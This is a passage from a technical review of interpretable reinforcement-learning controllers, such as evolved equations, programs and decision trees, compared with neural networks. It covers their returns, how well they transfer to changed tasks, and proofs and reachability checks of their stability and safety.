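a₁ = −0.32·s₁₂ − 1.46·s₈ − 0.83·s₁₀ − 0.11·sin(0.26·s₁₁ − 5·s₁₃ − 2.57·s₆ + 0.38) − 0.92

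The sine term can change the result by at most 0.11, so one could probably drop it and read the rest as a weighted sum. The third formula can't be simplified this way because it is a quotient whose numerator and denominator both contain an exponential of the product of two sums. Guo, Zhang and colleagues concede that their policies become less interpretable as the tasks become more complex. They give the average length of the Hopper formulas as 24.6 symbols per action, but this figure is too low because they evidently leave out coefficients. They list the cart-pole formula above at length 3, while its length would be 7 under the Siemens weights.

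To keep training stable, the program also replaces a quotient with zero whenever its denominator falls below a small positive limit. One bipedal walker formula divides by 3.26·s₂₃ − 1.45. With ordinary division, this term could become enormous or change sign as s₂₃ passes 0.44, but the program sets it to zero once the denominator falls below the limit. The rule avoids the blow-up that Hein and colleagues' physical cart-pole controller risked, but a reader who doesn't know about it will calculate the wrong action whenever it applies.

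The design of the search also greatly affected performance. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues replaced their method of removing connections with an ordinary penalty on large weights, the return fell from 309 to 7 on the bipedal walker and from 2,442 to 1,546 on Hopper. Results on the one-action tasks changed much less. A poor result on a robot with several joints may therefore be due to the search, even if a good formula exists.

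### Formulas with memory

An equation policy normally calculates its action from current measurements alone. *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) evolves formulas that also have memory, for systems whose sensors do not measure the whole state.

One of their tasks is to move a mass on a frictionless spring to a target position x* when only a noisy measurement y of its position is available. The best formula without memory was:

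u = 0.75x* − 0.11

The policy doesn't use the position measurement at all, because a force that depends only on position can make the spring stiffer or softer, or shift its resting point, but can't stop the swinging. Stopping it takes a force that opposes the velocity, which isn't one of the policy's inputs.

The best formula with memory has two internal variables, a₁ and a₂, whose rates of change are part of the policy:

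- u = 0.45(a₁ + x*)
- rate of change of a₁ = 2a₂ − u + x*
- rate of change of a₂ = −a₂ − 0.99u + y

We can work out by hand where the mass will come to rest. At rest, the force balances the spring, so u equals the position x. Without noise, setting the last line to zero gives a₂ = x − 0.99x = 0.01x. Setting the second line to zero then gives 0.02x − x + x* = 0, so x is about 1.02x*, which overshoots the target by 2%. This kind of result would be much harder to get by hand for a neural network with memory, which is a good argument for equations, although each extra memory variable makes the algebra longer.

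Memory also mattered on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up. With the velocities hidden, none of the formulas without memory succeeded, while those with memory performed about as well as small neural networks with memory. The best evolved formula beat the best network in three of seven experiments. The networks were more consistent between runs, and some searches for formulas with memory ended with policies worse than any formula without memory.

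The networks were not a strong baseline. They had five memory variables, and de Vries and colleagues trained them with an evolutionary method for the same number of generations as the formulas. On a simulated chemical reactor, where the formulas did better, the networks were still improving when training stopped. All the systems were also small, with at most four measurements and two actions. The results are still relevant to industrial plants because an internal variable can replace a long window of past measurements, such as the 180 inputs of the industrial benchmark.

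### Does running need a complicated policy?

Simple policies may be enough to control these robots, so the equation form may not be the reason that equation policies fail on them. In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht introduced augmented random search, which trains linear policies, and found that it could compete with the neural methods of the time on the MuJoCo running tasks. The method adds small random changes to all the coefficients, runs the robot with the changes and with their opposites, and moves the coefficients in the directions that earned more reward.

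A linear formula can produce a walking gait, so the failure of MacInnis and Heywood's formulas to reproduce a neural policy's gait may be due to the particular gait they were fitted to. Nothing in a network's training favours a gait that a linear formula can produce, so a formula fitted to the network's actions may never come near one.

However, linear policies can be long. The one for HalfCheetah has 102 coefficients, and a reader would struggle to see from them how the robot runs. Each coefficient has a clear meaning, but the gait depends on how they all interact with the robot's body and the ground.

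Much shorter policies can at least get a robot moving. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a language model write control programs and then tuned the constants in a simulator. Their policy for a two-legged cheetah has five terms. Each sets one joint's command to a constant times one input, and the sixth joint's command is always zero. The five terms score 15 by the Siemens weights.

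With this policy, the cheetah ran at 2.5 metres per second, where full reward requires 10, and got a return of 252 out of 1,000. The task was also easier than setting torques directly, because the policy chose joint angles and simple built-in controllers moved the joints there. The experiment shows that a very short formula can make the cheetah run, but Bosio and colleagues did not train a neural policy for comparison, so it is unclear how much speed was lost by keeping the formula short.

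Tuning the constants separately made a large difference. Without it, the language model's best cheetah program had a return of 159. For a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 actions, tuning raised the return from 34 to 153. This may help explain why searches that change constants at random do badly on robots with many joints.

The cheetah program also shows that readable code can mislead. According to the program's own description, the first eight inputs are positions and the next nine are velocities. But the language model named the fourth to sixth inputs "vel" and the seventh to ninth "ang_vel". Three of the four inputs the policy uses are therefore positions named as velocities, and someone who trusted the names would misunderstand how the robot runs.

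*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines linear policies with features that a language model proposes, including sine waves of the elapsed time, which can provide a rhythm for the gait. Augmented random search then fits the coefficients. The resulting controllers beat planning-based program synthesis on nine of ten MuJoCo tasks, and beat a planner with access to the true simulator on six.

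A high return on these tasks doesn't always mean that the robot is running, though. The standard rewards for Hopper and Walker2d include a bonus for every time step without a fall, so a robot can collect a fair amount of reward by staying upright.

### Actions, search budget and coverage

Formulas do much better when the search scores them by their return than when it fits them to a neural policy's actions, and this is the most consistent pattern in these experiments. Decision trees show the same pattern. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. It reports significantly higher performance than existing methods for interpretable trees, which often convert another policy into a tree after training.

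The number of actions also seems to matter, but less clearly. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher et al., 2026) describes an earlier comparison on eight MuJoCo tasks, in which evolved programs matched or beat neural policies on tasks with up to three actions and did worse on tasks with more. Robots with more actions usually have more inputs too, so it is hard to tell which causes the difficulty. Three actions is also not a fixed limit. The bipedal walker has four, and Wu and colleagues, using large populations, reached a high reward on HalfCheetah, which has six, with formulas of up to 512 symbols. With more actions, a search apparently needs either more computation or longer formulas, which soon become unreadable.

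There is very little evidence about coverage. Polenciuc compared data types using trees that copy actions, and the other experiments with formulas either used recordings of a neural policy or had unlimited access to a simulator. None fitted a world model to recordings of a walking robot and then searched for short formulas on that model, as GPRL does for the cart-pole. Such an experiment should include a linear policy tuned on the same world model. If the linear policy did as well as the evolved formulas, the benefit would come from restricting the policy, and the search for equations would have added little.

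## Tests on changed tracks, mazes and games

The Siemens researchers tested their policies from starting states that the recorded batch covered. Other groups have changed the task after training by giving a car a new track, enlarging a maze or shrinking a parking space. Their results are a common reason for believing that readable policies generalise better.

This evidence applies only indirectly to equations learned from a recorded batch of data, because most of these policies are small programs rather than single equations, and the researchers trained them with a simulator.

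Three well-known studies report that programs transfer better than neural policies. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all three and found that neural policies could pass many of the same tests after changes to their inputs or reward.

### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for programs that could steer and accelerate a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, using up to 29 sensors. They fixed the programs' general structure in advance, with "if" conditions that switch between PID formulas, and used a search to choose the conditions, sensors and constants.

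The search looks for a program that imitates a trained neural policy. It repeatedly runs the current program for a lap, computes what the network would have done in each situation, and adds these examples to its data. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

One of the resulting programs controls the acceleration:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)

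The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The edges of the track are at −1 and 1, so the car can rarely be that close to the centre. The program is therefore almost a single equation, which makes the racing result relevant to equation policies. When Verma and colleagues banned conditions, the lap time hardly changed on the easier training track (61.60 seconds instead of 61.56), but it rose by about six seconds on the harder one.

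The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column comes from the re-examination.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 |
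| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 |

The program was slower on the training tracks but finished all four new ones, while the network crashed on each. The program also performed better with faulty sensors. It relies heavily on the sensors for position and engine speed, but when these failed half the time, it still drove 1,976 metres on G-Track-1 before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

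Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program transferred well because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a more cautious version of the reward:

reward = v × (β·cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here v is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one β = 0.5. With either, going faster raises the reward when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. For a car on the centre line, the bracket is positive at angles up to 45 degrees with the original reward, but only up to 27 degrees with the cautious one. For a car pointing straight along the track, it is positive all the way to the edge with the original reward, but only halfway there with the cautious one.

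Of 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 with this reward, 13 learned to complete the track. Of those 13, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. Only 4 of 15 networks trained on Aalborg learned to complete it, but all four finished both new tracks.

These percentages leave out the networks that never learned to drive the training track. Of all the networks trained, only about a third of those trained on G-Track-1 and 27% of those trained on Aalborg finished each new track. Leaving out the failed networks is right for measuring transfer, since nobody would use a network that cannot complete its own training track, but including them helps show how much training it takes to get a usable policy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up on five tracks, also found neural training volatile, with the networks crashing most of the time on some tracks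 even without a change of track.

Speed does not fully explain which policies transferred to new tracks. The cautious networks from G-Track-1 drove more slowly than the program there, yet some of them crashed on the new tracks and the program did not. The Aalborg networks were faster than the program and still transferred. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper, so their own networks may differ from the earlier ones in more than the reward. They conjecture that the programs would crash too if the search optimised them better for the training track, but did not test this. The conjecture seems plausible for the program above, because its nearly constant target for engine speed leaves it little scope to speed up on a straight.

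### Karel on a larger grid

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It can sense whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right are free, and whether its own cell holds a marker. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for programs that combine these sensor readings and actions using conditions and loops. The programs contain no algebra, so they are much less like equation policies than the racing programs are.

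The researchers trained the policies on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested them on grids of 100×100. Each entry below gives the score on the small grid, then the score on the large one. The maximum score is 1.

| Task | Program | Network reading the whole grid | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
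| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Collect all markers | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The network that reads the whole grid cannot accept a larger one, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch at the new size. Its zeros therefore reflect a failure to learn at that size, not a failure to transfer. They also tried a version that accepts any size, which scored between −0.20 and 0.02 on the large grids.

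The recurrent network is a fairer comparison because it received the same sensor readings as the program. It needs memory because Karel's readings can be identical on the way up and down the stairs, but the right action differs. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced this memory with something much simpler by giving an ordinary small network the same readings plus its last action, which is enough to tell the two situations apart.

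That network, in the last column, kept a full score on four of the five tasks, while the program did so on two. The results are averages over 30 training runs. Neither policy could collect all the markers on the large grid. A full score was impossible in the test of the small network because the limit was 10,000 steps, and nearly 10,000 cells each needed a move and a pick-up.

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler network and the limited inputs available in the programs' language. A rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" depends only on neighbouring cells and works in a maze of any size. A network that takes the whole grid as input may instead learn features specific to the small grids it was trained on.

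Rajabpour and colleagues show that a neural policy can pass this test, but their comparison doesn't show that a network is as easy to train as the program. They searched a grid of 216 combinations of training settings, with three runs for each, and copied the program's scores from the 2021 paper.

### Leaving a tighter parking space

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied policies in the form of state machines, which have a few modes and conditions for switching between them. In one task, a car must leave a space between two parked cars without touching either. One learned policy works as follows:

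- Drive forward and to the left until the gap in front is at most 0.31.
- Reverse until the gap behind is at most 0.33, then go forward again.
- Repeat until the car can get out, then steer right until it is parallel to the lane.

The parked cars were 12 to 13.5 metres apart in training but only 11 to 12 metres apart in the test, so the car had to go back and forth more often in the test. A policy that repeats the same two movements can do this without learning anything new. The state machine succeeded in all 1,000 test runs, while the neural policy did well in training but badly in the test.

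The network did poorly partly because it struggled to learn the task itself. When Inala and colleagues added narrower spaces to the training range, its test performance first improved and then declined, because it no longer mastered the training range either. The training methods also differed, as the state machines learned from a teacher that could calculate good manoeuvres from a model of the car, while the networks learned by trial and error.

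The same study includes seven other tasks, most of which change the physics. On the cart-pole, Inala and colleagues doubled the pole's length and extended the run from 5 to 300 seconds. The state machine succeeded every time, while the network generalised poorly. But networks still worked with a heavier pendulum, a heavier two-link pendulum, a swimming robot with shorter segments and a mountain car with a weaker engine. The network got the weaker car up the hill in an average of 215 steps, and the state machine took 290.

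Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking test with 30 state machines and 15 networks. They tried each policy from 100 starting states.

| | State machines, training | State machines, test | Networks, training | Networks, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of starts solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The networks did slightly better than the state machines in the test on average, but none of them was reliable. Six had solved every training case, so an engineer would have had no reason to distrust them. The two successful state machines solved every case in both training and the test. Running 30 searches and keeping only policies with a perfect training record would therefore produce a good state machine but an unreliable network.

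Of the three re-examined tasks, parking provides the strongest evidence for programs, but only 2 of 30 searches succeeded. Inala and colleagues had reported the best of five training runs. At the later success rate, five runs would include at least one success about 30% of the time, so either the earlier study was lucky or its searches worked better than the later ones.

### Inputs, caution and selection

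Two neural policies can transfer very differently to new tracks if they receive different inputs. *TC-Driver* (2022) compared two such policies on three racetracks that neither had seen in training. The policy that also received a path to follow crashed in 12.7% of runs on average, and the other in 38.09%, although the policy with the path did worse on one of the tracks. If an equation had received the path and a network had not, readers could easily have mistaken the effect of the path for an advantage of equations.

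The same problem affects a task that Rajabpour and colleagues designed to favour programs. Their sparse maze has wide corridors, so following a wall is no longer enough. FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, produced a program that solved the maze at both 20×20 and 100×100. A recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11. But the program reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position and calculates a route before moving, while the network had only Karel's local sensors and had to explore the maze.

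A policy that drives close to the limit on its training track has little margin when the track changes, whether the policy is an equation or a network. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend is proportional to the square root of the bend's radius. A car that takes a bend at 95% of this speed will slide off at the same speed if the radius is more than about 10% smaller. At 80% of the limit, it can cope with a radius up to 36% smaller.

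Caution can come from the reward, as in the racing re-examination, or from a search that fails to find the fastest policy. In the second case, a restricted form may help transfer because it performs worse in training. One way to check is to compare policies with similar training performance, for example by stopping the network's training when it reaches the program's lap time. If the network then transferred as well as the program, less aggressive driving would be enough to improve transfer, without writing the policy as an equation.

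Counting only some of the training runs can also determine which method does better. Reporting the best of five runs favours a method whose results vary widely, while reporting the average penalises it. Leaving out runs that failed in training, as in racing, measures only how well a method does when training succeeds. On the same parking data, the networks have higher average test success, but the state machines have more fully reliable policies.

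### From one Adventure Island game to another

Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that are much closer to equations. Each possible action in a video game has a formula that rates it, and the ratings determine how likely the policy is to choose each action. A neural object detector finds up to 16 objects on the screen and passes their positions and velocities, 64 numbers in all, to the formulas.

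Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on the game Adventure Island 3 and then ran it, without adjusting the formulas or the detector, on Adventure Island 2, which has a similar style. They compared it with two neural policies that take pixels as input.

| Policy | Adventure Island 3 | Adventure Island 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with object detector | 3,250 | 1,950 |
| Network trained with PPO | 3,000 | 50 |
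| Network trained with A2C | 5,150 | 100 |

Versions of the networks saved earlier in training did not do much better on the second game, reaching at most 150 for PPO and 200 for A2C (another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm).

The formulas kept 60% of their score, while the networks kept almost nothing. But the formulas relied on a detector to translate the new graphics into familiar quantities, which the networks didn't have. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that separating detection from the choice of action may explain the difference. Isolating the effect of the formulas would require training a small network on the same 64 numbers. As in Karel, such a network might transfer just as well.

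The detector probably accounts for much of the formulas' loss too. Its precision fell from 85% on the first game to 52% on the second. In a separate experiment on Adventure Island 3, Zheng and colleagues tested partly trained detectors. The policy scored 2,271 with a detector precision of 68% and 1,091 with 42%. The score of 1,950 on the new game is between these two, about what a poor detector alone would have produced. The comparison is rough because the researchers refitted the formulas for each detector and scores may not be comparable between the games. Still, it suggests that the rules in the formulas carry over fairly well when the inputs are right.

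### Withholding part of the state space

None of these tests isolates the effect of the policy's form, and they change the task instead of removing part of the training data. Trivedi and colleagues came closer in an additional Karel experiment, where they withheld some marker layouts during training and then tested on all layouts. In the task of topping off markers, which has 512 layouts, the program scored 0.67 when trained on only 5% of them, compared with 0.81 when trained on all of them. The score of the network that reads the whole grid fell from 0.32 to 0.13.

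For collecting markers, the program's score fell from 0.45 to 0.01 when it trained on only 5% of the layouts, and the network's fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The reason is unclear, because 5% of the 2³⁶ layouts is still more than three billion, far more than any training run could visit. Chance or the way the researchers picked the subset may matter more than the number of layouts.

Some recent studies meet other parts of the requirement. Polenciuc (2025) and MacInnis and Heywood (2026) each trained different kinds of policy on the same recordings of walking robots, but tested them only on those robots. Rajabpour and colleagues gave their policies the same inputs in Karel, but trained them with a simulator.

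The cart-pole would suit a proper experiment, because GPRL already works on it and the true dynamics are available for testing. The training batch would cover only the left half of the track, and the tests would start on the right. The searches for equations and networks would use the same four state variables, the same reward and the same number of simulated steps. The researchers would select policies only by their scores on the world model, as an operator would have to. They would report every run, including how often the pole fell.

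Even then, the equation and the network might differ in how cautious they are. Training a network to copy the selected equation's actions on the left half of the track could remove this difference. If the copy is accurate enough, the two policies behave almost identically there, with the same caution and return. Any difference on the right half would then come from how each form extrapolates beyond its data. Fitting an equation to a network is also possible, but a short formula may not match the network closely enough.

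The world model needs a similar check, because it would have no data from the right half either. The researchers could repeat the search with the true dynamics, ending each simulated run when the cart crosses the centre. If the equations then performed better on the right half, the world model's errors there had led to worse equations.

The balancing laws are symmetric, which should help them on a level track but not on one that slopes only on the withheld side. Comparing how often the pole falls on each track would show how much of the equations' advantage depends on the withheld side resembling the recorded one.

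## Proofs about equation, tree and neural controllers

Tests check only a sample of starting states, whereas a proof covers every state in some region. If the policy is a short formula and the system is simple, the proof can fit on a page.

### A stability check by hand

Take the 13-symbol cart-pole law, which did well on the true dynamics. With θ for the pole's angle, ρ for the cart's position and dots for rates of change, it reads:

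F = k · (6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇)

F is the force in newtons, and k is the number of newtons per unit of output. Hein and colleagues limit the force to 10 newtons in either direction, but do not list the masses or state how the formula's output converts to newtons. The calculation below is therefore an illustration with textbook values (a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole with a half-length of 0.5 m, no friction), and its result may not apply to their controller.

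Near the upright position, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the equations of motion become linear:

- θ̈ = 15.78θ − 1.46F
- ρ̈ = −0.72θ + 0.98F

We insert the formula for F and look for motions that grow or shrink like eˢᵗ. The possible values of s are the solutions of:

s⁴ + 2.01k·s³ + (9.24k − 15.78)·s² + 13.48k·s + 14.34k = 0

The pole returns to upright if all four solutions have negative real parts. The Routh–Hurwitz test checks this without solving the equation. The coefficients a₃, a₂, a₁ and a₀, from s³ down to the constant, must all be positive, and a₃a₂a₁ must be larger than a₁² + a₃²a₀.

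| k | a₃ | a₂ | a₁ | a₀ | a₃a₂a₁ | a₁² + a₃²a₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.1 | 76.6 | 134.8 | 143.4 | 208,000 | 76,000 | Stable |
| 1 | 2.0 | −6.5 | 13.5 | 14.3 | – | – | Unstable |

So the law balances the pole if an output of 1 means 10 newtons, but fails if it means 1 newton. When the pole leans by 0.1 radians, gravity accelerates it outwards at 1.58 radians per second squared, and with k = 1 the push cancels only 1.02 of that. An engineer who copied the published formula and read its output as newtons would get a controller that drops the pole. The linear-quadratic regulator's law from the same comparison has much larger coefficients and passes the test when its output is read as newtons.

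The law is stable for any k above about 3.17. Making the cart and the pole twice as heavy has the same effect as halving k, so with k = 10 the law still balances the pole if both are three times as heavy.

All of this holds only close to upright. With k = 10, a lean of 0.14 radians (about 8 degrees) requires the full 10 newtons, and at larger angles the force no longer follows the formula. The calculation also assumes that the force changes continuously, but the controller of Hein and colleagues holds it constant for 0.025 seconds at a time.

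The same test works for a smooth neural policy. Near the balance point, the network behaves like a linear law whose four coefficients are given by its gradient, which software computes immediately. If the network pushes the cart even when the cart is exactly centred and the pole exactly upright, one first has to find the state in which the system does balance. The formula saves a little work here, but the proof is also possible for a network.

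### Proving that a controller fails

Further from the balance point, simple formulas can have faults that average returns hide. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such faults on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor and swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared three kinds of controller:

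- a deep network trained by reinforcement learning;
- formulas fitted to the deep network's actions, with constants then tuned to raise the return;
- small networks of 10 or 25 neurons, which they fitted and tuned in the same way.

For the pendulum they also included the formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published.

They then changed how the simulator calculates motion. The pendulum's training simulator updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the angle. The alternative, the explicit Euler rule, uses the old velocity to update the angle. Both rules approximate the same physical pendulum. The table shows average returns, with steps of 0.05 seconds for both rules.

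| Pendulum controller | Training simulator | Explicit Euler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Formula by Landajuela and colleagues | −150 | −703 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 |
| Fitted formula, constants tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Fitted formula, constants tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

The published formula performs as well as the deep network on the training simulator. With the other rule, the formula's return is five times worse, while the deep network's return hardly changes.

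To find the cause, Cyranka and colleagues searched for starting states with the highest penalty. Many led to persistent trajectories, which stay away from the target for a long time. Some of these were cycles that repeat forever. In one, the pendulum makes a full turn every 28 steps and never stops at the top.

A simulated cycle could be an artefact of rounding, so they proved that the cycles exist. In an exact cycle, each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. An approximate cycle meets these conditions with a small error, which they reduce using a correction step similar to Newton's method. They then use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain the true value. With it, they show that the correction step maps a tiny region around the approximate cycle into itself and brings any two points in the region closer together. By a standard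 theorem, the region contains exactly one true cycle.

For the pendulum, their tables list 109 proven cycles for ten fitted formulas and 10 for the formula by Landajuela and colleagues. They found none for the deep network. Comparing 109 with 0 exaggerates the difference, because the totals depend on how long the search runs and there were ten formulas but only one deep network.

It also matters where the cycles occur. Of the 109, 95 exist only under the explicit Euler rule, which tends to add energy to a swinging pendulum. Just five occur in the training simulator itself, and all five belong to one formula. The published formula is more worrying. It has no proven cycle in the training simulator, but it has one under both rules when the steps are as short as 0.001 seconds. At that step size the two simulators nearly agree with each other and with the continuous pendulum, so the cycle is probably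 a property of the real system that the coarse training simulator concealed. (The controller also acts once per step, so shorter steps mean that it acts more often.)

### Working out a fault from the formula

One of the fitted pendulum formulas is short enough to analyse by hand:

torque = −(1.074 · ω · cos θ + 3.064 · sin θ) / 0.482

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The motor's torque cannot exceed 2 in either direction, and the pendulum's angular acceleration is 15 sin θ + 3 × torque.

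Suppose the pendulum is at rest at θ = 2.73, about 24 degrees from hanging straight down. There sin θ is 0.4, and the formula gives −2.5, which the motor cuts to −2. The acceleration is 15 × 0.4 − 3 × 2 = 0, so the pendulum stays where it is while the motor pushes upwards at full strength, like a mountain car that tries to drive straight up the hill. If something moves the pendulum slightly, gravity brings it back.

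Cyranka and colleagues proved that, in the training simulator, a trajectory starting almost exactly there had not settled after 1,000 steps. Its return was −7,483. We calculate a return of about −7,457 for a pendulum hanging motionless at this angle.

Other bad trajectories are less serious. The worst return for formulas of the next size up was −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which equals −1,000 × π², the return for a pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time. The formula gives zero torque there, like the one-symbol mountain car policy on the valley floor. A slight nudge starts the swing, because the formula then pushes in the direction of motion. Many of the other persistent trajectories also begin with the pendulum hanging almost still, and reach the top after about ten seconds.

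### The cart that runs away

On the cart-pole swing-up, the number of bad trajectories doesn't distinguish the controllers, because the tables list five per simulator setting, 30 in total, for each formula and for the small network. Only the severity of these trajectories can differ. Cyranka and colleagues measured severity with a penalty that also rises with the speed of the cart and the pole, and they let runs continue after the cart had left the track.

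In the training simulator, the most closely examined formula had an average penalty of 2,257, compared with 404 for the small network and 426 for the deep one. In its worst runs, the pole stays nearly upright while the cart keeps speeding up. The formula cannot respond to the cart's position or speed because its only inputs are the sine of the pole's angle and the angular velocity. The networks' advantage here may come from using information that the formula lacks.

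The controllers rank differently by worst case than by average. When the researchers switched the integration rule, one trajectory of the small network had a penalty of 2.7 million, about 70 times the formula's worst. With the step also halved, the search found a trajectory of the deep network with a penalty of 396,000, compared with 11,204 for the formula. The deep network also has four proven cycles, but they are mild, with the pole wobbling within about 0.06 radians of upright.

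Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters. The pendulum results fit this, but the cart-pole's worst cases do not. Two small systems with one deep network each are also weak evidence for a general rule.

### Is copying a network to blame?

The fitted formulas come from imitation, which performed poorly in the experiments described earlier. One fitted pendulum formula had an average return of −1,061 before the researchers tuned its constants. Tuning raised the average to an acceptable level, but it may have left faults in states that contribute little to that average.

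Imitation cannot fully explain these results. Landajuela and colleagues found their formula by scoring candidates on the return each one earned, and it also has cycles. The small pendulum network went through the same imitation and tuning as the formulas, but its performance fell less when the simulator changed.

A more likely cause is that the search scored formulas by their average return in one simulator, and correcting a rare fault in a formula with few constants changes its behaviour everywhere else. This rigidity also makes it harder for a formula to exploit a flaw in the world model. Reinforcement learning with random exploration may also have taken the deep network through more of the awkward states. One could test this by evolving formulas on several simulators at once, or by including the worst starting state in the score, and GPRL would allow both. GPRL does not copy a network,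 so whether its own formulas have such cycles is a separate question.

### Following all the states at once

A single bad trajectory proves that a controller is unsafe, but proving that it is safe requires ruling out all bad trajectories. The usual method is reachability analysis, which starts with all possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps.

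The toy system used earlier shows how this works. The deviation x follows next x = 1.1x + u, and the policy is now a decision tree with one test: if x is positive, u = −0.2, otherwise u = 0.2. Let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. The test splits this interval in two:

- from 0 to 1, the next x lies between −0.2 and 0.9;
- from −1 to 0, the next x lies between −0.9 and 0.2.

Together, the new intervals cover −0.9 to 0.9, which is inside the starting interval of −1 to 1. This single step of calculation therefore proves that the deviation can never leave the starting interval, however long the system runs.

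If the equation u = −0.6x replaces the tree, the deviation x halves at every step. For x between −1 and 1, 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and u lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Simple interval arithmetic adds these ranges to get −1.7 to 1.7, so the proof fails even though the policy is better than the tree. The range is too wide because it is calculated as if the two terms varied independently, when both contain the same x. Simplifying 1.1x − 0.6x to 0.5x first gives the correct range of −0.5 to 0.5.

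Verification software has the same difficulty with larger systems. It calculates sets that are somewhat too big, and the excess can accumulate. The software may therefore report a safe system as "unsafe", but a "safe" verdict is still a proof.

### Repairing decision trees with counterexamples

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses reachability analysis to verify decision trees and then improve them. Trees suit this method because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states and holds one fixed action. The program splits the current set of states along the tree's tests, computes which states each piece can reach next under its action, and repeats.

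In König and colleagues' version of CartPole, all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. A run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. They first checked six trees with returns close to the maximum of 500. The program could not verify any of the trees for 200 steps, and it could verify one for only 27.

Some of these verdicts might have been false alarms, so the researchers also simulated 100 million starts. One tree failed in 12 of them. A test with 1,000 random starts would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure, so the tree would almost certainly look perfect in an ordinary evaluation. Its return is high because the failures are too rare to noticeably affect the average, not because the reward was badly chosen. The reward counts every step before a failure, so failing early lowers it.

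When a tree fails verification, the program traces the counterexample states back in time (ten steps in CartPole) to a point where a different action could still help. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier states. König and colleagues compared this with the same loop without counterexamples, where all training runs start from ordinary states.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
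|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car, runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car, average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the gain came from further training and repeated checks, but the counterexamples increased it further and saved time. On CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved about as much as ten rounds without them.

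The CartPole figures are lower limits because 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples ended when the verifier ran out of memory. Each test in the tree can cut a set into more pieces, and the pieces multiply from step to step. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. At CartPole's usual 50 steps per second, 92.7 steps are less than two seconds of balancing, although earlier work on trees had reached only 10 steps. The proofs also came with a 73-point drop in average return, which König and colleagues suspect happened because the new training runs stopped at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps.

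For the mountain car, "safe" means that the car provably reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The program divided these positions into 16,384 small intervals and, before the repair, could prove success for 56% of them on average. False alarms were rare in a coarser check, where 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal. The 53 successes in 60 runs are not fully independent, because the runs began from only six different trees.

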